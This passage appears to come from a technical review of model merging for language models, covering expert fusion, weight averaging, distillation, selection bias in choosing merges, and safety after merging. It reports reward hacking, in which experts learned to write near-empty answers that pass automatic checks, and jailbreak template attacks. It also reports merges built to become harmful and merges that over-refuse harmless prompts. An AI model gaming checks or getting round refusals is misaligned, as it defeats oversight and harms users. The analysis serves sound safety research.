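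Shopee groups its tests under e-commerce, languages, general ability, and a set covering agents, reasoning and code. There is no safety category, although the general-ability tests come from internal tasks and might include some safety questions. Shopee also filtered harmful content out of the reasoning examples before fine-tuning. This changed the training data for one of the two models that were merged, but it doesn't measure how the merged model responds to harmful requests.

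### Merging experts trained by reinforcement learning

Meituan and T-Tech each used reinforcement learning to train three experts in parallel from its own SFT checkpoint. Both had found that the domains interfered with each other when trained together. Meituan attributes this to differences in answer length. Its training system updates the model without waiting for the slowest answers, so mixing domains made successive batches very different.

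Tsymboi and colleagues found that each reward had its own loophole. The instruction-following model learned to write nearly empty answers that passed the automatic checks. The function-calling model learned to call a tool whenever it was in doubt. The reward for general answers encouraged long ones. Separate runs allowed a separate remedy for each:

- For instructions, they penalised answers that passed the checks but scored below a stronger model's average on a reward model.
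- For function calling, they added examples in which no available tool fitted the request. In a trial, this raised the rate at which the model correctly called nothing from 78.3% to 88.5%.
- For general answers, they penalised excess length.

#### Meituan's three-step fusion

Meituan combined its experts by working on their task vectors, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_SFT, measured from the shared SFT checkpoint.

1. **Normalisation** balances the sizes of the task vectors. If one expert's weights moved four times as far as another's, a plain average would give its training roughly four times the influence.
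2. **Dropout** removes some of the individual changes, on the assumption that many are redundant. Fewer surviving changes means fewer places where experts collide.
3. **Erasing** removes changes that go against the majority. Suppose the three experts changed one weight by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.01. The average change is 0.013. Setting the −0.01 to zero raises it to 0.017.

The description gives no target size, dropout rate or coefficients, so outsiders could not repeat the fusion even if they had the experts. If the dropout is random, as the name normally implies, merging the same experts twice with the same settings would produce two slightly different models, and a test result would apply only to the one tested.

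Erasing may also risk losing behaviour that only one expert learned. The method treats one expert's change as interference when it runs opposite to the others, but that change could equally be what gave the expert an ability the others lack.

#### T-Tech's two-stage SLERP

Tsymboi and colleagues merged the instruction and function-calling experts with SLERP and then merged the result with the general expert. SLERP between models A and B is

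$$\theta(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A+\frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B,$$

where Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 (model A) to 1 (model B). Experts with a common starting point usually have a very small angle between them, and the formula is then almost a plain weighted average. At an angle of 0.01 radians, the halfway point is only about 0.001% larger than the average.

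The choice of coefficients therefore probably mattered more than the arc. In the first stage, the developers set separate coefficients for the two main components of each layer, choosing among 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for one and using a complementary pattern for the other. In the second stage, they used 0.8 throughout but did not state which of the two models this favours. They found all these values by grid search, testing combinations from a fixed list.

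Their two-stage merge scored 69.57 on a test built from T-Tech's own traffic. Merging all three experts at once scored 64.42 with SLERP and 63.76 with TIES. But the single-step SLERP had only one coefficient per expert, so it could not be tuned as finely, and the comparison includes no plain linear merge. The best merge order beat the other two by at least 3 points on the same test, but the coefficients were kept fixed, so moving an expert to another position also changed its share of the merged model.

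The published scores make it possible to work out how much of each expert's improvement the merge kept:

| Test | Shared SFT checkpoint | Expert for that skill | Merged model | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, English | 68.59 | 72.25 | 72.27 | 100% |
| Function calling, Russian | 58.18 | 66.73 | 65.96 | 91% |
| T-Tech's own requests | 66.00 | 70.73 | 69.57 | 75% |
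| Difficult Russian chat prompts | 92.45 | 95.26 | 93.87 | 51% |
| Instruction following, Russian | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.799 | 30% |

The last figure is uncertain because merging neighbouring checkpoints of the same experts changed that score by about 0.003. Even so, a single merge kept all of the improvement on one skill and less than half on another. T-Tech had no safety expert, and these numbers can't be used to predict how one would fare.

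#### What each developer did after merging

Meituan trained the fused model again with general reinforcement learning to improve creative writing and instruction following, and to prevent core abilities "like safety" from getting worse after the fusion. Meituan doesn't say whether it had measured such a decline or was guarding against one.

Meituan shows results in maths, coding and agentic tasks for the fused model before this last stage. It says the safety evaluation tested the model after the whole training pipeline, so it is unusually clear which version the safety scores describe. On private test questions, the finished model scored 93.7% for harmful content such as hate speech and self-harm, 97.1% for crime, 93.0% for misinformation and 98.8% for privacy. It beat all six comparison models in the first three areas.

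The finished model did well on Meituan's test, but the figures don't show whether the fusion had weakened safety or whether later training had restored it. Meituan presents the figures as a measure of how well the model refuses harmful requests, but a model that refused everything could score just as highly. Meituan doesn't report an over-refusal rate alongside them.

The scores also don't apply to the next version. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor of the same size. Meituan again trained experts in parallel, then combined them by "model-level and data-level merging", a phrase the report doesn't explain. Model-level merging presumably resembles the earlier fusion, and data-level merging might mean training on examples from all the experts. The evaluation covers maths, web search, tool use, general reasoning and coding. It includes no safety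 tests, although Meituan may have repeated the earlier ones without publishing the results.

Tsymboi and colleagues also tried training after the merge, because the format of tool calls and answers had drifted slightly. A short round of SFT raised the score on difficult Russian chat prompts from 93.87 to 94.12, but it lowered the score on T-Tech's own requests from 69.57 to 68.10 and slightly reduced instruction following and function calling, so they dropped it. This shows that training after a merge can undo some of what the merge achieved. It doesn't conflict with Cohere's result, because the polishing that considerably improved Command A was far longer.

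T-Tech's main results are therefore for the merged weights. They cover dialogue, instruction following and function calling, but include no refusal or safety scores. T-Tech advises checking the model's tool calls before running them. It also released a public model trained with the same recipe but without its internal data, which scored close to the deployed model on most tests. Outsiders can test the public model for safety, but T-Tech's staff use a model with different weights.

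### Averages used during reinforcement learning

Some averages, such as Meta's averaged reward models for Llama 3, influence a released model without becoming part of it. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) explains why a developer might average reward models.

An assistant trained against a reward model for long enough starts to exploit its errors, gaining reward while the assistant's answers get worse. This is called reward hacking. One cause is that the assistant drifts towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Another is that the preference labels contain mistakes.

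Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models on the same comparisons and averaged their weights equally. The models shared pretraining but differed in data order, settings such as the learning rate, and the SFT checkpoint they started from. An ensemble of reward models would take more compute to run, and the researchers found that it also retains the wrong labels its members have memorised. This memorisation differs between training runs, so averaging the weights weakens it and preserves what the runs have in common.

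They tested the method on summarising online posts. As training went on, a separate control reward first rose and then fell, a sign of reward hacking. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the peak and delayed the fall. An assistant trained against an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. The same large model that had supplied the preference labels judged these comparisons, so the figure measures how well the assistant satisfied that model and is only indirect evidence of what human readers prefer.

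Averaging can also steady post-training while it is under way. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Indian education company PhysicsWallah built for science and maths exams. During a reinforcement learning phase of about 5,000 steps, the developers merged several earlier checkpoints whenever the reward stopped rising. They used an exponential moving average, which gives older checkpoints less weight. Training then continued for another phase of about 700 steps. The developers tested the model every 50 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out questions. The released weights are therefore probably a single checkpoint whose earlier training included averaging.

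### Joint training and distillation

Developers can give one model several skills without merging weights. One way is joint training, which puts all the domains into a single run. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Nano, according to Rastogi and colleagues. Another way is on-policy distillation, which starts from separate experts, as merging does, but uses them as teachers for a new model.

T-Tech compared joint training with its merge on the 32-billion-parameter model. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, joint training scored slightly higher than the merge on general requests (70.27 against 69.57) but lower on Russian function calling (60.88 against 65.96), and its instruction-following score fell from 0.787 to 0.770. Joint training roughly matched the merge only when Tsymboi and colleagues started from the general expert and used 1.7 times the training budget. It was also sensitive to the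 mix of domains, which the team would have had to tune again after adding a skill.

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) from Fudan University and Tencent compared all three approaches using the same experts and data. They used the open model Qwen3 in its 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions and trained an expert for each of five domains: maths, science, coding, instruction following and agentic tool use.

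- For merging, they added 60% of every expert's change to the starting model.
- For joint training, they ran reinforcement learning on 87,699 examples, of which 25% were maths, 22% science, 22% code, 19% instruction following and 12% tool use.
- For distillation, they trained a new copy of the starting model under the guidance of all five experts.

In distillation, the model in training (the student) writes its own answer to a prompt. The expert for that prompt's domain then reads the answer and supplies its own probabilities for each token. Training minimises

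$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

in which π_θ is the student, πᵢ is the expert, s_t is the prompt with the answer so far, and D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In practice, Wu and colleagues used only the token that the student had chosen. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the expert gave it 0.1, the difference in log-probability is ln 5, or 1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the expert gave it 0.8, the difference is −0.5, and training makes it more likely.

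The student therefore gets guidance at every token, but only on the kinds of prompt the developer includes. An expert in refusing harmful requests would teach the student little unless the prompts contained such requests.

| | Starting model | Separate experts | Merging | Joint training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests, 4B | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Average of eight tests, 8B | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
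| AIME 2026 (maths), 8B | 14.6 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| IFBench (instructions), 4B | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| IFBench (instructions), 8B | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| Total GPU-hours, 4B | – | 5,220 | 5,220 | 3,042 | 5,960 |
| Total GPU-hours, 8B | – | 4,670 | 4,670 | 3,138 | 5,569 |

Merging, joint training and distillation have similar average scores but differ on individual skills. Merging and joint training both beat the maths expert at maths, because training in science and coding also helped. Both lost much of the improvement in instruction following, to which the other domains contributed little. Distillation stayed close to the experts in every domain and rarely beat them, since it rewards the student only for matching them.

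Once the experts are trained, merging them takes minutes, while distillation took another 741 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 899 for the larger. Joint training needs no experts, so it takes the least compute for a developer starting from nothing.

The five coefficients in this study's merge are 0.6 each and sum to 3, whereas a linear merge such as Cohere's would keep only 20% of each change if it weighted five experts equally. Wu and colleagues could use such large coefficients because the experts' changes hardly overlapped. In the layer they examined, the cosine similarity between the maths and science changes was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It was close to zero for pairs involving instruction following or tool use.

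On IFBench, the merged models kept 57% and 66% of the expert's gain, close to the 60% of the weight change that the merge applied. We might expect this if the other experts neither help nor harm the skill, though SmolLM3's recovery on long inputs shows that scores don't always change in proportion to the weights. Instruction following was also the skill that T-Tech's merge preserved least.

Safety training may have as little in common with maths and coding as instruction following does. If so, distillation would probably preserve a safety expert's behaviour better than a merge with small coefficients. The study had no safety domain, so it did not test this. Outside its five domains, it tested factual recall and reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents, and none of the three methods scored below the starting model on either.

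Wu and colleagues also tested whether combining experts lets a model solve problems that the starting model could not. With one attempt per AIME problem, the smaller models beat their starting model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. With 32 attempts, no combined model did measurably better than the starting model. The experts had made correct answers more likely without adding solutions beyond those the starting model could already find. Similarly, if safety training makes a harmful answer rare without removing it, a test with one attempt per prompt could miss it.

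Several developers have recently chosen distillation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay, Don't Resample*, call it part of the common recipe for the most advanced models, and name Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. The three differ in how the teacher guides the student. Kimi K3's training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at each step only for the token the student generated. DeepSeek-V4's training compares them for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the student more information. MiMo-V2-Flash combines the generated-token comparison with a reward for the outcome of the whole task, so the student can be trained to do better than its teachers.

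Distillation has its own drawbacks. The student must work through every task again, including any searches or programs it runs, and an expert must score each token. Yue and colleagues also point out that the student inherits any drift in the experts, meaning unwanted changes from their own training. A successful distillation copies these changes along with the useful ones, while a merge would scale both down.

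To reduce the computation needed, they saved the answers and scores from the experts' own training and replayed them to the student in the original order. Three experts, each trained for 300 steps, produced about 460,000 recorded answers. The student learned from the saved scores and from the finished experts' probabilities, without generating any new answers. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method did better than ordinary distillation with about a third of the computation. Shuffling the records made the results worse, probably because the early answers came from models that still resembled the untrained student. The researchers tested the student on 16 sets of questions in maths, web-style search and database queries, all of which measure capability.

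## How is one merge chosen from many, and what does the choice do to its scores?

Once the input models exist, a developer can make dozens of merges with very little compute and choose among them by their evaluation scores. Cohere adjusted Command A's merge coefficients by testing one candidate after another, and NVIDIA took the best of three averaging windows for Nemotron 3 Super. Choosing by score favours merges that are better, but it also favours merges that scored well by chance, so the chosen merge's score tends to be too high.

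### Why the best score is too high

A model's benchmark score estimates its true accuracy from a sample of questions. If the true accuracy is 70%, the score on 500 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. Suppose a developer makes 20 merges with this same true accuracy and keeps the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent, that score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations too high, so the developer will report about 73.8%. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. A single merge has only a 3.4% chance of scoring more than 1.82 standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about half.

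If the merges differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the test errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring of 20 merges will lead the average merge by about 4.2 points, but only a fifth of that lead, 0.8 points, will reappear on new questions. Choosing it is still better than picking at random, but reporting the full 4.2 points overstates the gain.

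The same thing happens when developers choose between whole models. In a simulation of LMArena ratings, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 private variants and publishing the best raised the top rating by about 50 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, note that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 in this way before one release.

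### Similar merges inflate the score less

Merges of the same models tend to fail on the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated. If every pair of candidates has the same correlation r, each error is the sum of a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which merge wins. Only the separate parts inflate the winner's score, and their standard deviation is √(1 − r) times that of the whole error. The table gives the expected inflation for equally good candidates, in standard deviations of a single score.

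| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

Yang and Chen measured such correlations in families of fine-tuned models and found that they depend on how the developer computes the score. For five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.90 across the pooled questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 for the plain average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 maths problems, accounted for 91% of the variance in that average, and the models' errors were much less alike on it than on the larger one. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants required the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

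They didn't measure merges. But a family of models trained with DPO, which had moved the weights very little, had a correlation of 0.81, so merges with neighbouring coefficients may well be at least as similar. Choosing among identical models wouldn't inflate the score if they all gave the same answers. But when a model samples its answers at random, even two copies of it can get different scores.

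### What a fresh test set does

A developer can remove the bias by testing the chosen merge on questions that weren't used to choose it, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to new questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) showed this on 14 public benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. On average, the top model scored 2.38 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half.

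The inflation of the top score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks, and using half the tasks makes it about 1.4 times as large. On the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest figure came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

A developer who can't hold out any questions can instead estimate how much choosing the winner inflates its score. Xu and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of the tasks, ranked the models again on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They scaled this excess to the full number of tasks and subtracted it from the top score. In the split-half test, the correction cut the average gap from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method needs only the results for each question, which a developer comparing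 merges already has.

A fresh test set gives an independent check only once. If the developer rejects the merge after seeing its score and tests another on the same questions, the developer is now using those questions to choose a merge.

### Twenty-two merges and an unmerged winner

Few developers publish the candidates they rejected. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) do so in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, which describes Soofi S, a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters. They held the learning rate constant for 20 trillion tokens, lowered it to a hundredth of its peak over the next 5 trillion, and kept it there for another 1.6 trillion. They chose the last checkpoint of that stage as the base model. They also ran a final decay to zero over 0.3 trillion tokens, but saw no clear benefit and discarded it as a training stage.

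They then tested 22 merges of checkpoints from the end of training. Some were equal averages of up to 16 checkpoints, some gave later checkpoints larger weights, and some combined two checkpoints with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.1 and 0.9. They compared the merges on four measures: multiple-choice accuracy and bits per byte, each measured separately in each language. Bits per byte is lower when the model predicts text better. One merge had incomplete results, which left 21 to rank against the chosen checkpoint. The best by average rank was an equal average of all 13 checkpoints from the final decay.

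| Measure | Chosen checkpoint | Best merge |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 77.39% | 77.28% |
| German accuracy | 80.10% | 80.34% |
| English bits per byte | 0.4390 | 0.4396 |
| German bits per byte | 0.3656 | 0.3637 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 9.25 | 3.00 |

The merge was slightly better in German and slightly worse in English. Droste and colleagues kept the unmerged checkpoint because no merge was clearly better overall and they had already used that checkpoint for their main evaluation and as the starting point for long-document training. Switching would presumably have meant repeating that stage, which used 100 billion tokens.

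The developers had chosen their data mix by average rank, but by that measure at least seven merges beat the checkpoint they kept. However, ranks ignore the size of a difference. When 22 candidates have almost the same score, a tenth of a point can move a candidate many places in the ranking.

The German gain is also small enough to be partly luck. If the merges were no better than the checkpoint and their scores varied independently by 0.13 points, the best of 21 would appear to gain about 0.24 points. The listed merges all did a little better than the checkpoint in German and a little worse in English. This suggests a real trade-off, but the merges share many checkpoints, so their results are not independent evidence.

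The best merge's inputs come from the final decay, so it also contains training that the chosen checkpoint never had. A merge of 16 checkpoints ending with the chosen one is a fairer test of averaging. It gained 0.17 points of German accuracy and lost 0.02 points in English. Under the noise argument, averaging should have only a small effect here because the learning rate was already very low.

### When an AI system chooses the merge

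AI systems can now run this search themselves. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents eight GPUs and a limited time to improve a 9-billion-parameter model by changing its training data, training method and sometimes its harness (the software that passes commands and results between the model and its environment). The agents could test candidates on validation tasks as often as time allowed. A separate grader then tested each agent's final choice once on hidden tasks.

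In the run on command-line tasks, the agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two models that each solved 10 of 50 validation tasks, then merged them:

| Merge | Validation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0.25 of the first model, 0.75 of the second | 12 of 50 |
| Equal average of three checkpoints | 10 of 50 |
| 0.30 of the first model, 0.70 of the second | 5 of 50 |

The agent selected the merge that solved 12 of the 50 tasks, two more than the original models. With so few tasks, a lead of two could easily be due to chance.

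Chance could also explain the fall from 12 to 5, although it looks more serious. If the two merges were equally good and their results independent, a gap of seven or more would arise about 11% of the time. But they attempted the same tasks, so the probability depends on which tasks each solved. It is 1.6% if the higher-scoring merge solved all five tasks that the other did, and 14% if they solved none in common. Peng and colleagues don't report which tasks each merge solved. The two scores are also the highest and lowest of at least three merges, and among three equally good merges with independent results, a gap this large would arise about 20% of the time.

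The settings make a lucky or unlucky run more likely. Each candidate attempted each task once, with randomly sampled answers, so the same merge could have scored differently on a second attempt. The two merges also had almost the same weights, and much larger changes in coefficients had made little difference to Command A. Evaluating both merges several more times would have been more useful than trying another coefficient.

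On the hidden tasks, the selected system scored 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the agent's starting system. The selected system had new training data and a revised harness as well as the merge. The grader never tested the original models or the other merges on the hidden tasks, so it is unknown whether merging helped there. The drop from 24% on validation to 13.5% doesn't measure selection bias, because the hidden tasks came from a different benchmark.

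Two other agents also selected systems that had solved 12 of the 50 validation tasks, but on the hidden tasks one scored 22.4% and the other scored 8.9%, which was no better than the starting system.

### The best separate models may not make the best merge

Merging only the models that score best on their own would save on testing, but it could leave out useful checkpoints. Khalifa and colleagues' search had already given useful shares to weak checkpoints, and *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) found a similar effect in image classifiers. It compared checkpoints chosen for their own accuracy with checkpoints chosen for their accuracy after ensembling and related steps. On photographs with many wrong labels, the first group had an error rate of 29.9% alone and 25.4% after those steps. The second group was worse alone, at 31.2%, but better afterwards, at 24.1%. On a related dataset with clean labels,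 the second method did not improve accuracy.

One explanation is that models which have memorised different mistakes perform badly on their own, but combining them cancels many of the mistakes. How well this works for merged experts depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained experts in maths, code, instruction following, several languages and safety from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved each expert at eight points, from a quarter to five times the training length that gave the lowest loss on held-out data from its own domain.

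With simple averaging, the merged 4-billion-parameter model solved 64.8% of maths problems when the experts were trained for a quarter of their best training length, 45.6% at their best length, and 20.3% at five times that length. With TIES, the score was 54.9% at the experts' best length and peaked at 66.7% at three times that length. The researchers suggest that long training adds changes specific to each expert. Simple averaging includes these changes in the merged model, while TIES discards many of them because they are small or conflict with other experts' changes.

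One study reports that the best training length beat the usual one for every method and model size. That finding alone is weak evidence, because the usual length was one of the eight tried and the best of eight scores can't be lower than any of them. The averages behind it also combine scores from the best length for each domain, and often no single merge achieved them all. Choosing the best scores has much too small an effect to explain the trends in maths. But the study used one model family, small add-on sets of weights called adapters, and a learning rate that never fell. An earlier study of other models found that TIES got worse when the experts were trained for longer.

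### Behaviour that nobody measured

Developers choose among merges using only what they measure. If they don't measure refusals of harmful requests, a merge that refuses too few of these requests is neither more nor less likely to be chosen for that reason. The choice can still affect refusals indirectly if refusal rates vary with something the metrics reward.

Choosing the merge with the highest score also shifts its expected results on other measures, by an amount that depends on how closely they correlate with that score. Suppose that refusal rates among 20 merges have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of −0.4 with the selection score. The highest score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above average, so the chosen merge's refusal rate will on average be about 2.2 points lower than a typical merge's (1.87 × 0.4 × 3). If the correlation were zero, there would be no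 average shift, but the chosen merge's refusal rate could still be several points above or below the rest.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured refusals separately from accuracy, so their results show how choosing a merge by accuracy would have affected refusals. The table compares merges of experts that were each trained for their own best length with the merges that scored highest in maths.

| Model size and method | Harmful requests refused, usual length | Harmful requests refused, best length for maths |
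|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, simple averaging | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.8B, TIES | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| 2B, simple averaging | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 2B, TIES | 36.0% | 16.5% |
| 4B, simple averaging | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| 4B, TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% |

With TIES, choosing the merge by maths scores would have more than halved the refusal rate in the 2-billion-parameter model and raised it by 15 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter one. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which fits a test of 200 prompts, and on a test of that size neither change is likely to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the recipe that improves accuracy also strengthens safety, but with TIES this holds only at the largest size. A developer could not have predicted from the accuracy scores whether refusals would rise or fall.

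Selection can also leave out an expert that supplies a particular behaviour. The greedy soup, one of the methods in the study, chooses experts by accuracy. Its 4-billion-parameter models refused at most 23% of harmful requests, while those made with TIES refused at least 51%. The researchers think the greedy method may have left out the safety expert because including it lowered accuracy, though they don't list the experts it kept.

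If a safety test played no part in choosing a merge, its result for that merge is free of the winner's curse. This is no longer true if the developer keeps trying merges until one passes. Suppose the limit is 3 unsafe answers to 100 prompts, and every merge gives unsafe answers 5% of the time. Each merge then has a 26% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten merges with independent errors, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes, even though it is no safer than the others.

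## Can safety tests of the separate models stand in for tests of the merged one?

Developers who merge models often have safety results for the input models already, and testing a new merge takes far more work than making it. But a merge may fail a safety test that every input model passed. For example, suppose a model passes if it complies with at most 5% of a set of harmful requests. An average of several models that pass could still comply with more than 5%.

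Averaging the weights of models that pass a safety test doesn't guarantee that the merged model will pass it. It would if the passing models formed a convex set, meaning that every model on the straight line between the weights of any two of them also passed. But two small networks that both compute 2x can average to one that computes 2.25x, and refusing a request is a far more complicated function of the weights. Only experiments can show how often a merged model passes the tests that the separate models passed.

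Few experiments test exactly this question. In many, one of the models was unsafe before merging, or each model passed a test of its own speciality but failed a test of the other's. These cases still matter because a developer may have tested refusals thoroughly on a safety expert and hardly at all on a maths expert.

### From one bad model to ordinary merges

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that common merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise, so one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. To address this, they generated safety examples and optimised the merge on those as well as on the other skills. Roy, Patel and colleagues cite this work in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (2025) as evidence that merges can fail even when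 every input model is safe. That overstates the finding, which concerned input models that were already unsafe.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. As a control for another experiment, they merged pairs of ordinary models, each made up of a chat model and an instruction-tuned model from the same family. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set, that produced a harmful answer.

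| Family | Chat model | Instruction-tuned model | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

The merges were about as safe as their inputs. But the Llama 3 merge would have failed a 2% limit that both of its inputs would have passed. The merge differs from the worse input by only about six answers, so the difference could be chance.

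*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a similar result for all ten pairings of five specialists built on aligned Llama 2 models. The merges complied with almost none of the AdvBench requests when there was no attempt to trick them. The published rate is an average over the ten pairings, so one merge could have complied more often than the rate suggests.

Safety tests of the separate models can badly understate the danger of the merged one if someone builds the models to hide it. Li and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose merges gave harmful answers to 72 to 85% of the requests. They describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals, which fits the Mistral pair. But the altered Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers 26.3% of the time, up from 3.1%, so a careful test of that model before merging would have revealed a problem.

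### Which test did the inputs pass?

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each merge, they took one of the three and added the weight changes from either a model specialised in maths or a model that no longer refused requests. They varied the merging method and the coefficient, then tested every merged model on 400 harmful requests.

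The effect of the maths changes depended on the starting model. Qwen had complied with 20% of the requests and Llama with 17%, and merging in the maths changes lowered these rates to as low as 9% and 7%. The researchers attribute most of this drop to scoring errors on copyright requests. Mistral had complied with 48%, and every maths merge raised that to more than 50%. The four merging methods gave almost the same results, so the choice of models mattered more than the choice of method.

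When a merge uses only one specialist, a coefficient of 1 gives that specialist, so some merges can be compared with both of their inputs. On a subset of 50 requests, the Mistral model complied with 25, the maths specialist with 29, and a merge with a coefficient of 0.6 with 32. The merge was worse than both inputs, but it complied with only three more requests than the maths specialist.

The kind of test was a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues repeated the requests with automated attacks, including a set of public prompt templates designed to get around refusals. Maths merges of Qwen and Llama had looked similarly safe on plain requests, but under the template attack the Qwen merges complied 66 to 76% of the time and the Llama merges 22 to 24%. A merge of a third model, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 2% of plain requests and 60% of those using the templates.

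The unmerged Gemma model complied with 64% of the requests under the same attack, so merging hadn't caused the weakness, and attacking the model before the merge would have given a good warning. When a model passes an easy test, developers learn little about how that model or a merge made from it will behave on a harder one.

Ma and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights, so that testers would not need to generate answers. They measured how much each specialist's changes overlapped with the difference between an aligned model and a version altered to stop refusing. The measure flagged models altered in the same way, which had an overlap of 99%, while maths and code specialists scored about 0.1%. But it missed a model that had lost its refusals in a different way, which also scored 0.1%. Merging that model into Qwen raised compliance from 20% to 47%.

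### When refusal overwrites recognition

Safety covers several skills, and a merge can keep one while losing another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, showed this with Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-following model. They fine-tuned one copy to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse harmful prompts written to evade safeguards. They then merged the two in equal shares, using linear averaging, SLERP, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES (DARE-TIES).

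| Model | Harm level rated correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Rating model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merges kept most of the ability to refuse but lost most or all of the ability to rate harm. They also refused 19 to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the starting model. A developer who tested each input model only on its own skill would have seen scores of 77% and 88% and might have expected the merge to be good at both. Testing each input model on both skills would have shown that neither model was good at both.

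Choudhary and colleagues trace the imbalance to the sizes of the two models' weight changes. The refusing model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating model on about 9,000. In each layer, the refusing model's changes were roughly four to five times as large. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't simply cancelling each other. Where one model's change raised a weight and the other's lowered it, the refusing model's change was larger 73.5% of the time. TIES keeps the larger change in such a conflict, which explains why it favoured refusal.

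The size of the changes is a less complete explanation for the linear merge, which includes half of each model's changes regardless of their size. The larger changes could still dominate what the network computes, but half of the rating model's changes may also be too little to produce a correct rating, even without the other model's changes. Averaging the rating model with the unmodified starting model would help separate these explanations.

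The researchers retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced its largest changes. The linear merge's rating score then fell from 12.7% to 10.5%, though it should have recovered if the size of those changes had been the main obstacle. Only DARE-TIES fit the size explanation, with its rating score rising to 20.0% and its refusal rate falling to 29.2%. The retrained model was also worse at refusing before merging, so the experiment did not test size alone.

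Choudhary and colleagues also searched each model for a small set of attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between positions in a text, that it needed for its task. The merged models could hardly rate prompts. They still relied on 49 to 65% of the heads that the rating model had needed, but what those heads computed had changed.

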